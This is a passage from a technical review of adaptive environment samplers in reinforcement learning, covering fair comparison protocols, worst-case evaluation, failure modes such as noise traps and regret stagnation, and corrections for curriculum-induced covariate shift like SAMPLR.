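Uniform sampling ranks last when the methods are compared at either number of updates, and first when they are given equal time. With five runs per method, its lead over ACCEL could be due to chance, but its lead over Prioritized Level Replay is fairly clear.

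*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) criticizes current methods for assuming that the sampler and the agent can interact without limit. A fair comparison gives both samplers the same amount of whatever is scarce, which is usually steps with a slow physics simulator and computing time with thousands of environments on a graphics processor. Giving them equal numbers of updates makes sense only when scoring environments takes almost no extra steps or computing time. The safest approach is to report steps, computing time and updates, and to plot success over the whole of training. On two robots in the quadruped benchmark, agents were still improving after a billion steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

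The step count should also include every agent's steps. The quadruped benchmark counts scoring steps towards the budget but leaves out those of PAIRED's second agent, so PAIRED ran twice as many steps as the other methods and took almost twice as long. The original version of PAIRED still trailed the best methods on four of the five robots. The early tests of Active Domain Randomization likewise left the reference episodes out of the count.

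### Choosing the test environments

Hand-made environments can represent situations that people care about, but there are usually only a few of them, and a different selection might favour a different method. Randomly drawn environments cover the parameter range more evenly, but competent agents may solve almost all of them, which makes differences between the methods hard to detect.

The quadruped benchmark tested methods on random terrain and on structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on. On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty was not the best on structured terrain. On the Barkour robot, a version of ACCEL that scores by learning progress solved 59% of the random terrain and the promotion-and-demotion curriculum solved 60%. On structured terrain they solved 30% and 43%, a gap that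 a test on random terrain alone would have missed.

A test also needs a known maximum success rate. The benchmark counts an episode as a success if the robot stays upright and ends far enough from its starting point. But some commands make the robot turn, so even if the robot Spot followed every command perfectly, it would end far enough away in only 62% of episodes. Without that figure, a reader might blame the sampler for failures that the commands caused.

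For worst cases, Rutherford and colleagues propose a protocol based on conditional value at risk (CVaR):

1. Draw 10,000 random environments that are known to be solvable.
2. Run the trained agent for ten episodes in each.
3. Select the α% of environments with the lowest success rates.
4. Run new episodes in those environments and average the success rate.
5. Repeat for every training run, then report the mean and standard error.

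At α = 100%, this is the ordinary average. The new episodes in step 4 remove the bias that comes from ranking and scoring environments on the same episodes.

The new episodes do not correct mistakes in selecting the environments. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 20% in 100 of the environments and 60% in the other 9,900. With ten episodes each, only about 48 of the 100 hardest environments are in the selected 1%, and the rest are ordinary environments where the agent had bad luck. The average success rate in new episodes would then be about 41%, twice the true worst-case rate. When α is small, running more episodes in step 2 is worthwhile, at least in environments near the cutoff.

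The protocol also requires a way to identify solvable environments. A program can check a maze by searching for a path, but people may not know what a robot could achieve on rough terrain. If at least 1% of the environments are impossible, every method's true score at α = 1% is zero.

CVaR scores each agent on its own worst environments, so it does not show whether one method beats another in the same environments. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compare success rates environment by environment. Chance alone can produce differences in this comparison. If two identical agents each succeed half the time and play ten episodes per environment, each will appear better than the other in 41% of environments, and they will tie in the rest. The quadruped benchmark calculates the difference chance alone would produce and reports it beside the measured one.

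### Sampling For Learnability and its rivals

Rutherford and colleagues compared their method, Sampling For Learnability, with uniform sampling and earlier adaptive methods in four domains. In single-agent navigation, every method solved the vast majority of the 10,000 test environments, and average success rates were nearly equal. In the worst cases, however, Sampling For Learnability did better than the others over a wide range of α.

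In the multi-agent version, four robots had to reach their goals without colliding. The earlier adaptive methods did not beat uniform sampling. Sampling For Learnability beat every other method, both on 100 random maps and on hand-made maps with up to ten robots. The researchers matched the number of updates across methods, so Sampling For Learnability had more computing time. A run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of graphics card.

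In the mazes, most methods performed about equally well on the hand-made tests, but Sampling For Learnability was significantly better in the worst cases. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat Prioritized Level Replay and uniform sampling with computing time matched to the replay method. The researchers could not test ACCEL there because the tasks came from a fixed database and could not be edited. They trained ten agents per method in the mazes and single-agent navigation, and five in the other two domains.

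The contents of the buffers help explain why the earlier methods did poorly. Averaged over training, agents succeeded about 85% of the time in the environments that Prioritized Level Replay stored, and at least 94% of the time in those that ACCEL stored. These environments had an average learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, no better than randomly drawn ones, so the samplers were mostly replaying environments the agent had mastered. The environments that Sampling For Learnability selected had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

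The researchers also swapped the algorithms' scores and left the rest of each algorithm unchanged. Replay methods improved when they used learnability, and Sampling For Learnability got worse when it used positive value loss. This is good evidence that the score accounted for much of the difference. Combining learnability with the regularly rebuilt buffer still worked best, so the buffer probably helped too.

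### Comparisons with many samplers

The inventors of a method usually know best how to make it work, so testing many samplers with the same procedure is a useful check. Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) did this early on in *TeachMyAgent*, comparing seven samplers against uniform sampling on a two-legged walker that had to cross stumps. They tried a similar number of settings for each method and trained 32 agents per method in most experiments.

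They also varied how much expert knowledge the samplers received. In the low-knowledge condition, a sampler could use the return that counted as mastery but not information about which environments were easy. The table shows the percentage of 100 test tracks that agents mastered under that condition. ALP-GMM is the sampler that clusters environments by learning progress.

| Challenge | Uniform sampling | Automatic domain randomization | ALP-GMM |
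|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 80% of environments impossible | 18.0 | 7.8 | 43.5 |
| Half of environments trivial | 18.0 | 22.2 | 43.0 |
| Agent reset twice during training | 27.8 | 21.2 | 41.6 |
| Easy and hard regions shuffled | 30.3 | 17.0 | 44.2 |
| Different bodies and learning algorithms | 22.3 | 15.6 | 31.3 |

Automatic domain randomization did poorly here because it had to start from a random environment, which was often one the agent could not handle. When the researchers gave it an easy starting point, it was among the best three methods on three of the five challenges. It stayed worse than uniform sampling when easy and hard regions were shuffled, because impossible regions blocked its expansion. ALP-GMM did about as well without expert knowledge as with it. (Portelas was one of its inventors, so the comparison was not fully independent.)

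Another method, SPDL, was significantly worse than uniform sampling in 11 of 15 experiments. Romac and colleagues point out that SPDL is designed to perform well on a bell-shaped distribution of environments, while their test tracks were spread evenly. The result therefore reflects this mismatch more than how well SPDL performs on its target distribution.

Two years later, DeepMind tested adaptive sampling on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent that gets several attempts at each new task in a simulated 3D world and must learn from the earlier ones. The training pool held 25 billion tasks. The researchers compared uniform sampling with Prioritized Level Replay and with a simpler filter. The filter ran the agent ten times on a task and compared its scores with those of a policy that did nothing. It rejected tasks where doing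 nothing worked too well, where the agent already succeeded too often, or where the agent's scores hardly varied.

Both methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling, whether the researchers counted training steps or arithmetic operations. Prioritized Level Replay did better than the filter, particularly when the agent had many attempts. At first, though, replay led by training steps and the filter led by arithmetic operations. The researchers ran each method only once because they had seen little variation between runs. A single run is reasonable for showing a large gap over uniform sampling, but it gives weaker support for ranking replay above the filter.

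The quadruped benchmark of October 2026 is a more independent test. It is not an exact replication of earlier work, because its version of learnability sampling uses a replay buffer and not the regularly rebuilt one. These are the success rates on two of its robots, with random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty:

| Sampler | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
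|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Uniform, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| The same, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

Robust replay clearly improved on full-range uniform sampling on these two robots, but not on the other three. Mixing in easier terrain, without using scores, did better than robust replay in three of the four columns. The random test terrain is fairly easy, which favours methods that practise on easy terrain. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixed version also beat the full-range version on structured terrain. Full-range uniform sampling was not among the best methods for any robot even on random terrain at full difficulty, which is exactly what it trains on.

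### Explore first, target later

Liu and Chen's own sampler, PATH, combines an easy start with a late switch to targeting. It assumes that a developer can say which changes make an environment harder, such as adding blocks to a maze or raising a stump. The first phase involves no regret estimates:

1. Keep a large set of environments, each at the start of its own path from easy to hard.
2. Draw environments from the set uniformly and train the agent on them.
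3. If the agent's average return in an environment reaches a threshold, replace that environment with a randomly chosen harder version.
4. If the agent has not reached the threshold after 20 to 25 visits, or the path has reached its end, start a new path from an easy environment.

After at least 200 paths have ended, PATH switches to drawing environments in proportion to their positive value loss. When the agent masters a high-scoring environment, the sampler adds several harder versions of it and drops low-scoring environments. It also keeps adding new easy environments, which helps catch forgetting.

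The following results are success rates after equal numbers of updates, averaged over five runs. Leaper is a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river.

| Test | Uniform | Prioritized Level Replay | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-made mazes | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 random mazes | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 random walker terrains | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
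| The same, with narrower ranges | 4.3% | 9.6% | 27.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 new Leaper levels | 57% | 45% | 51% | 66% |

In the first two rows, PATH never reached its second phase, so the random paths alone produced those results, in about the same computing time as uniform sampling. The maze results therefore support progressing gradually from easy to hard but give no evidence for targeting high regret.

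Liu and Chen tested the phases separately on a shorter maze run of 10,000 updates. The full method solved 76% of the hand-made mazes, compared with 70% for random paths throughout and 59% for targeting throughout. Standard errors were up to about 10 points, so the gain from switching is uncertain. The results were clearer for the walker, where random paths led early but levelled off, while targeting throughout improved slowly and eventually overtook them. The full method did best on new terrain and took about 100 hours, compared with 160 for targeting throughout and 60 for random paths.

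Early targeting narrows coverage because it sends many paths out from a few environments. If each path teaches the agent to handle ten environments, ten paths that don't overlap would cover 100. Ten paths that start from the same place and share seven environments would cover only 37. The regret scores also distinguish poorly between environments at this stage, because the agent is bad at nearly everything. When the sampler removes the lowest-scoring environments to make room, it may abandon paths on which the agent was just starting to improve.

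Later, once random paths have covered most of the range, new ones mostly pass through environments the agent can already handle, so a targeted search becomes worthwhile.

Unlike uniform sampling, PATH receives information about which changes increase difficulty. Liu and Chen tested how much this matters by replacing some of the steps to harder mazes with jumps to random ones. In the shorter maze test, success fell from 76% to 53% when 30% of the steps were replaced and to 43% when half were. Both results are well above the 18% from uniform sampling, so a rough order of difficulty is apparently enough to help.

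### When uniform sampling is hard to beat

Uniform sampling is a strong baseline when random environments already give the agent most of the practice it needs. Rutherford and colleagues repeated their worst-case test on easier environments, with at most half the usual number of obstacles. The methods performed almost identically in the mazes, but Sampling For Learnability kept its lead in the navigation simulator, probably because steering around even a few obstacles is difficult there. The number of obstacles therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an adaptive sampler will help.

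A small training set also favours uniform sampling. The Leaper agents trained on 300 environments, for an average of about 27,000 steps in each, so even uniform sampling revisited every environment many times. Neither Prioritized Level Replay nor ACCEL showed any advantage over uniform sampling, and the differences between the three were within the noise.

An adaptive sampler loses its advantage when its scores fail to identify useful environments, as in multi-robot navigation. If scoring is slow, a sampler that beats uniform sampling after the same number of updates can still do worse after the same amount of time. Uniform sampling is much easier to beat when most environments in the range are impossible or trivial. But a uniform mixture of easy and hard environments may then recover much of the difference without extra computation, so an adaptive sampler should have to beat that mixture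 too.

Which result matters more depends on how the agent will be used. If it will meet roughly the same mix of environments as in training, and an occasional failure does little harm, the nearly equal averages in single-agent navigation are a good reason to keep uniform sampling. If one bad failure could wreck the robot, the worst cases matter more, and the better sampler made a difference in those cases that was not visible in the average.

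## When the sampler fixes on environments that teach nothing

An adaptive sampler can do worse than uniform sampling if it spends most of its draws on environments where the agent has nothing to learn. The scores alone seldom reveal this, because these environments have high scores. It helps to log how often the sampler draws from each part of the parameter range, along with the average score and the agent's success rate there.

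### Impossible environments

Mehta and colleagues met this problem in their first lunar-lander experiments, where the main engine's strength ranged from 6 to 20. Active Domain Randomization drew mostly weak engines and produced useless agents. Mehta and colleagues inspected the simulation and found that a lander with an engine strength below about 8 always hit the ground too fast. They raised the minimum to 8, and the sampler then favoured weak engines only mildly.

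The discriminator's reward probably explains why the sampler fixes on these environments. The reward falls once the agent stops crashing, but when the engine is too weak to land at all, the agent keeps crashing and the reward stays high. The method's random restarts and the repulsion between its particles did not prevent this.

The researchers present the failure as a benefit, because the lopsided draws showed which part of the range was bad before anyone tried the agent on a robot. They add that uniform sampling would have trained on the same degenerate environments without revealing them. This is partly right, but a uniform sampler would have drawn strengths below 8 in only a seventh of its episodes, which would have done much less harm. A plot of return against engine strength would also have exposed the bad range under either sampler.

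This failure appears in the logs as a region that the sampler draws more and more often while the agent's success rate there stays at zero. If a program can check solvability, the simplest remedy is to filter out impossible environments before scoring. Ranking by failure rate worked for Rutherford and colleagues because of this filter. With it, failure rate was the only alternative score that matched Sampling For Learnability on both the worst-case test and the hand-made maps in their robot-navigation simulator.

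A cruder filter gives a score of zero to any environment the agent has never solved. When tested with a score that otherwise rises as the success rate falls, this filter did about as well as learnability in the navigation simulator but struggled in XLand-Minigrid, perhaps because one lucky success gives a nearly impossible task almost the highest score. The filter also discards solvable environments that the agent has not solved yet, so the sampler needs some uniform draws to find them again later.

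A sampler can also avoid impossible environments without a filter if its score depends on how unpredictable the agent's results are. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) tested this in a maze without doors, where the agent has to use a ramp to climb over the walls. In 86% of random layouts, the agent starts in a room with neither the ramp nor the goal and can't earn any reward. The sampler learned to avoid these layouts with all three prediction-based scores tested, because an agent that always earns zero is easy to predict and the scores for those layouts soon fall.

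The opposite mistake is to miss a solvable region. Romac and colleagues found that no sampler got a climbing robot to master more than 1% of test tracks in their hardest benchmark, but the robot could learn well when they restricted training to a suitable part of the range. A success rate of zero is a reason to investigate a region before removing it, for example by training a fresh agent there.

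### Random outcomes

Scores based on unpredictability have a different weakness, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by rewarding an agent for observations it could not predict and putting a television in its maze. The agent could change the channel, and the television drastically slowed its learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the problem by separating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and does not shrink. Surprise includes both, so the more an agent learns, the more a score that measures surprise reflects randomness.

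A fair coin that decides success whatever the agent does keeps most of the scores a sampler might use high, including learnability, which stays at its maximum of 0.25. The harm grows as training succeeds. Suppose a sampler chooses among ten environments in proportion to learnability. A coin decides the outcome in one, and the agent can master the other nine, where its success rate is always the same:

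| Success rate in the other nine | Learnability of each | Share of draws for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 74% |

A short trial run would barely reveal the problem. Weighting by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, limits the coin's share to 34%, but the coin reaches that share as soon as the other scores drop below 0.25.

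Kanitscheider and Edwards tested a similar trap in their maze. At the start of each episode, a coin decided whether the agent would earn double the usual reward or none, which left the average reward unchanged. They compared two scores that use value networks, which predict the agent's return:

- **Value prediction error** is the difference between the predicted return and the actual one.
- **Value disagreement** is half the difference between the predictions of two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same returns.

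When the sampler used prediction error as its score, it chose only easy mazes throughout training. The agent reaches the goal sooner in an easy maze, so it spends more time beside it, where each step can earn reward. If it spends 100 steps there, its return is 200 or 0 depending on the coin, and even the best prediction, 100, is always wrong by 100. If it spends only 20 steps there in a hard maze, the error is 20. Value disagreement does not have this problem because both networks learn to predict the average return, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. With that score, the sampler moved from easy to hard mazes, and the agent did about as well in the hard ones as it had without the coin. With uniform sampling, the agent did not learn to solve any hard mazes.

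Prediction error did worse than uniform sampling even without the coin, although the sampler moved sensibly from easy to hard mazes. A log of difficulty alone would not have revealed the problem. Kanitscheider and Edwards suspect that the sampler chose hard mazes where tiny differences in the starting position changed the outcome unpredictably. But noise does not ruin prediction error everywhere. In a hide-and-seek game, every training run that used prediction error reached the most advanced stage of play, compared with 89% for value disagreement and 25% for uniform sampling.

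Scores based on gradients are also sensitive to noise. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, trained an image classifier on four groups of images in which 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels were unpredictable. When the sampler used prediction error as its score, it favored the noisiest groups. Noise also degraded a score based on the squared length of the gradient. PACE may have the same weakness because it scores an environment by the size of the update it causes, though a classifier is a much simpler learner than an agent.

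The researchers' own score compares each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Random gradients point in different directions and mostly cancel out in the average, so they match it poorly. With this score, the sampler drew from the four groups almost equally. This keeps it from fixing on a group that teaches nothing, but uniform sampling does too. In a second test without random labels, the classifier learned no faster with the new score than with uniform sampling.

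Noise is especially risky when the sampler can control it. Kanitscheider and Edwards point out that a sampler rewarded for keeping the success rate near a target can add noise until even a perfect agent succeeds at that rate. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) likewise predicts that samplers that seek intermediate difficulty will favour partly random goals. Parameters that mainly add luck, such as the strength of random gusts, are therefore better drawn from a fixed distribution.

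In the logs, a noise trap appears as an environment with a high score and an intermediate success rate that stays flat over many visits. An agent stuck on something it can learn could also produce this pattern, so a useful check is to train a copy of the agent on that environment alone before limiting how often the sampler draws it.

Another possible remedy is to fix the simulator's random seed and treat it as an environment parameter. This works well if the coin decides success whatever the agent does, because the agent always wins with one seed and always loses with the other, so both have a learnability of zero. It fails if the agent has to call heads or tails. An agent that knew the seed could always be right, but one that can't see it is right half the time. Each seed then has a regret of 0.5, and no policy can eliminate the regret on both.

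### Regret that cannot fall

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls the resulting failure regret stagnation. Its main example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do in both is to guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each.

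The sampler can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. The regret there is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never reaches the goal. A sampler that maximizes regret will therefore converge on the two T-mazes and never draw an ordinary maze. The minimax regret guarantee still holds, because the largest regret is 1 and no policy can lower it. But it holds regardless of how many ordinary mazes the agent can solve, even if it can solve none.

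The problem requires environments that look the same to the agent but call for different behaviour. Monette and colleagues note that randomness in an environment can also keep regret from falling. Scoring environments by learnability doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because an agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives the mazes the highest possible score.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It keeps the original guarantee and then improves the agent wherever that guarantee leaves its behaviour open:

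1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game and note which environments the sampler uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour for every history that can occur in those environments. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far.
3. Solve the game again, with the sampler restricted to the remaining environments and the agent free to change its behaviour only in other histories.
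4. Add the environments from the new equilibrium to the fixed set and repeat until none remain.

If π is the policy from the previous round and Θ′ is the set of environments used so far, the new policy π′ has to satisfy

π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) for every history τ that π can produce in Θ′

and is otherwise free. The agent therefore keeps its regret in the earlier environments. Its largest regret in the remaining ones can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, because the agent could always keep its old policy. In the example, the first round fixes how the agent behaves in the T-mazes and the second trains it on ordinary mazes, which it can recognize from what it sees. The restriction has a cost if a remaining environment looks just like an earlier one, since the agent then has to behave the same way in both.

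ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates this with several buffers. It runs robust Prioritized Level Replay on the first buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts a second buffer and rejects any environment whose whole history could have come from the first buffer. All rounds use a single network. To protect what the network has learned, the algorithm updates it only on the parts of an episode that distinguish the new environments from the earlier ones. In practice, the researchers use a few buffers, such as four.

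In one comparison, ReMiDi and robust Prioritized Level Replay both received the true regret, so poor estimates could not affect the result. Each method had ten training runs. When the sampler could choose T-mazes, the replay method trained almost entirely on them and did poorly in ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other mazes and did better. In another test, the sampler could blindfold the agent. The replay method trained almost entirely on mazes where the agent was blindfolded, though its agents still solved many of the test mazes.

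The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling a wrong one earns −1. In some environments the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others it has to guess and the rewards are multiplied by ten. A random guess when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret when it is visible is never more than 2. The replay method therefore almost never sampled environments where the answer was visible, and its agents failed even in those. ReMiDi agents did as well as the replay agents when the answer was hidden and were always right when it was visible.

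In the final test, simulated robots had to walk while the sampler disturbed their movements. The sampler could instead choose a task in which the robot had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return for walking without disturbances:

| Robot | Robust Prioritized Level Replay | The same, choosing low returns | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
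| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include regret that cannot fall. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well everywhere and partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to single out the worst cases. Their main comparisons also omit uniform sampling, which would have kept drawing ordinary mazes. ReMiDi requires checking whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier environment. The researchers could compute this exactly in their tests, but it would be difficult with camera images or noisy sensors.

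Stagnation is visible in the logs when the sampler keeps drawing the same environments and their regret stays flat, even though the agent still fails in others. A simple remedy is to move these environments to a separate list that gets a small, fixed share of the draws. This lacks ReMiDi's guarantee but doesn't require comparing histories.

### Forgetting and narrowing

A neural network uses the same weights in every environment, so training in hard mazes can change how an agent behaves in an empty corridor. If the sampler has stopped drawing corridors, the agent gets no training that would correct the change, and the sampler gets no new scores that would show it. Its last record for corridors may still be a success rate of 100%. The trainer can catch this by regularly running the agent in a fixed set of easy environments, without training on them, and comparing the results with the sampler's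 records.

The sampler also has to respond quickly. Romac and colleagues simulated extreme forgetting by resetting the agent twice during training. A method that trains a generative network to propose goals of intermediate difficulty then did worse than uniform sampling, because its buffer and network adapted too slowly to the weaker agent.

Forgetting becomes more likely when the draws narrow to a few environments. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced Prioritized Level Replay, warn that the sampler can collapse onto a limited set unless scores fall with repeated visits. In their best settings for 16 video games, which use a temperature of β = 0.1, the top-ranked of 200 environments receives 99.9% of the draws based on score. The sampler moves on only if that score falls or if the staleness term, which favours environments not visited for a long time, selects something else.

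In those games, the method needed both scores and staleness to beat uniform sampling, and it worked best with a staleness share of ρ = 0.1. With 200 environments, that share brings the sampler back to each one about once every 2,000 replayed episodes. In a set of grid worlds, the best share was 0.3. *Avalon-M1* (2026) still uses this formula, with a staleness share of 0.05 and gentler weights. But staleness does not help every sampler. When Jiang and colleagues tested a sampler based on learning progress, its best version did not use staleness, and it scored 19.8 on one game, against 26.8 for uniform sampling.

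Uniform draws can also include environments the sampler has never tried, but the evidence that these draws help is mixed. Rutherford and colleagues found that they helped slightly in mazes but not in robot navigation. In Mehta and colleagues' puck-pushing task, the agent trained on uniform draws still forgot how to handle slippery pucks.

The case for repulsion between particles is weaker, because no ablation isolates its effect and it failed to stop the pile-up on weak engines.

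A sampler can work better when it controls less of the environment. In the hide-and-seek game, Kanitscheider and Edwards let one sampler place the boxes and the ramp while the players started in random positions. Agents trained with a second sampler, which also chose the players' positions, did much worse. The researchers suggest that the random positions kept the first sampler from settling on too small a set of environments.

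To measure narrowing, a trainer can calculate the effective number of environments, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is environment i's share of recent draws. This number is 200 if the sampler draws 200 environments equally often. If the sampler instead weights them by 1/rank and the ranking stays fixed, it is about 21.

A low number is not always a problem. In robot navigation, Sampling For Learnability worked better with a buffer of 100 environments than with larger ones, and it replaced the whole buffer every 50 updates. A low number is more worrying when the same few environments stay in use for a long time, especially if the agent's results on the fixed easy set are getting worse.

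## When hard training conditions misrepresent real ones

A sampler can avoid every impossible and uninformative environment and still train an agent that acts wrongly. An agent that can't see some feature of its surroundings has to guess, and it learns from training how often each guess is right. If icy roads are more common in training than in reality, the agent will expect ice too often.

### Visible and invisible ice

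Suppose an agent drives across bridges and can't tell which are icy. At full speed it earns 10 on a dry bridge and −100 on an icy one, and at low speed it earns 5 on either. If 2% of real bridges are icy, full speed is better because it earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 on average. Low speed becomes better once more than about 4.5% of bridges are icy. If a sampler makes 30% of the training bridges icy because the agent finds icy bridges hard, the agent learns to drive at low speed on every bridge.

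An agent that can see the ice doesn't have this problem. It learns to slow down on icy bridges and speed up on dry ones, and the share of icy bridges in training affects only how fast it learns each habit. Partial evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the wheels slip ten times as often on an icy bridge as on a dry one, a slip raises the probability of ice from 2% to 17% in reality, but from 30% to 81% in training.

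Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift: the curriculum changes how often each environment parameter takes each value, compared with the deployment distribution. The shift is harmful if, after some history of observations and actions τ, the best policy under the sampler's distribution differs from the best one under the deployment distribution. The value of a policy π after that history is proportional to

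Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

where θ stands for the environment parameters. Only P(θ), the frequency of each environment, depends on the sampler. If the history is compatible with just one θ, the sum has a single term, and changing P(θ) cannot change which policy is best. This assumes that the sampler gives some probability to every environment that occurs in deployment. If several values of θ remain possible, their frequencies matter. That can happen because the outcome is random or because finding out would cost too much, as when a driver would have to stop and test every bridge.

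Samplers that choose goals don't cause this problem, because the agent knows its goal. Uniform sampling can cause it, since a uniform draw of the ice rate between 0 and 1 makes half of all road sections icy on average. (When Obando-Ceron and colleagues write about "curriculum-induced distribution shift", they mean something else, namely how a changing set of training environments affects the network's ability to keep learning.)

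### A choice between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open. In the last room it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is correct in each environment, and nothing the agent sees reveals which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct with probability 0.7, so the expected returns are

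always apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1
always banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

The agent should always eat the banana, even though the apple is usually correct. If q is the share of environments where the apple is correct, the two choices are equally good when 3q = 10(1 − q), or q = 10/13 (about 77%). A sampler that raises the apple's share from 70% to 80% therefore makes the apple the better choice in training.

Maximizing regret pushes the share towards this threshold. While the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 where the apple is correct and 0 elsewhere, so the sampler picks mostly apple environments. If the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 where the banana is correct, and the sampler switches to banana environments. At equilibrium, the apple is correct in 10/13 of the environments and the agent eats the banana 10/13 of the time. Even that agent would average only about 2.8 at the true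 rates.

In the experiment, the apple's share kept swinging widely. After 200 million steps, robust Prioritized Level Replay, which replays environments with high estimated regret, performed worst. Agents trained on random environments at the true rates reached a return of only about 1.0, because they struggled to get through the rooms. The best agents were trained with a sampler that controlled the number of rooms but not the fruit. They learned to choose the banana and solved more complex layouts. The shift did less harm when the apple was correct 50% or 30% of the time, which are further from the threshold.

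### Racing on black ice

In a second experiment, the researchers put invisible ice on a car-racing track. An icy tile has no friction, so the car can neither accelerate nor brake on it. The ice rate of each track came from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of about 6%. They trained ten agents per method for five million steps and tested them on Formula One circuits.

The table shows average returns. "Random tracks" corresponds to uniform sampling in this experiment, and ice appears at its realistic rate. SAMPLR is the researchers' method.

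| Ice in the test | Random tracks | Regret-based replay | Replay with true ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Regret-based replay came last in every row. Under realistic ice, the difference between it and random tracks could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 21 and 23. The difference of 75 between it and replay with true ice rates is much clearer. These two methods differ only in how they sample the ice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the shift.

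The two corrected methods did equally well under realistic ice, but SAMPLR was clearly better at ice rates of 40% and 60%. Only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate above 40% in the assumed distribution, so SAMPLR's advantage there hardly affects the average return. It matters if a crash on such a track would be very serious.

Regret-based replay showed the agent too little ice, even less than random tracks did, although ice makes driving harder. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on ice-free tracks because returns on them are higher. For example, an agent that earns 640 of a possible 800 on a dry track has a regret of 160. If it earns 100 of a possible 200 on an icy track, its regret is only 100, although it has lost a larger share of the possible return. The direction of the shift is therefore hard to guess, so it is worth logging how often each hidden condition occurs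 in training and comparing that with the deployment distribution.

### Two ways to correct the shift

The simpler remedy is to take the hidden parameters out of the sampler's control. The sampler still chooses the shape of the track or the number of rooms, but the simulator redraws the ice or the fruit at its true rate each time. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It requires knowing how the hidden parameters are distributed in deployment and being able to redraw them separately from everything else. But the agent gets no extra practice in rare conditions, which probably explains why naive grounding scored 75 at 40% ice, while SAMPLR scored 195.

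SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the sampler choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them. At each time step:

1. A belief model combines the deployment distribution with the history of the episode to calculate how likely each value of the hidden parameters is.
2. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car and uses those probabilities to redraw the ice on every tile the car has not visited.
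3. The agent acts, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
4. The agent trains on this result, which also goes into the regret estimate. The first simulator continues the episode on the original track.

After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the expected ice rate on the rest of the track is (1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋). If four of the first ten tiles were icy, the expected rate is 5/26, or 19%, even if the sampler chose a track with 40% ice. So the agent practises in the middle of a badly iced track, but the tiles ahead are as likely to be icy as they would be in reality for a car with the same history.

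In the fruit game, the two remedies are the same, because the hidden parameter affects nothing until the final reward.

Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, a SAMPLR agent is close to optimal in every environment the deployment distribution can produce, given what the agent can know. This is stronger than being close to optimal on average, because an agent could lose 1,000 points in a condition that occurs once in 1,000 episodes and its average would fall by only one point. The proof assumes the policy can use the whole history, but the racing agent's network had no memory, so its good results don't follow directly from the proof.

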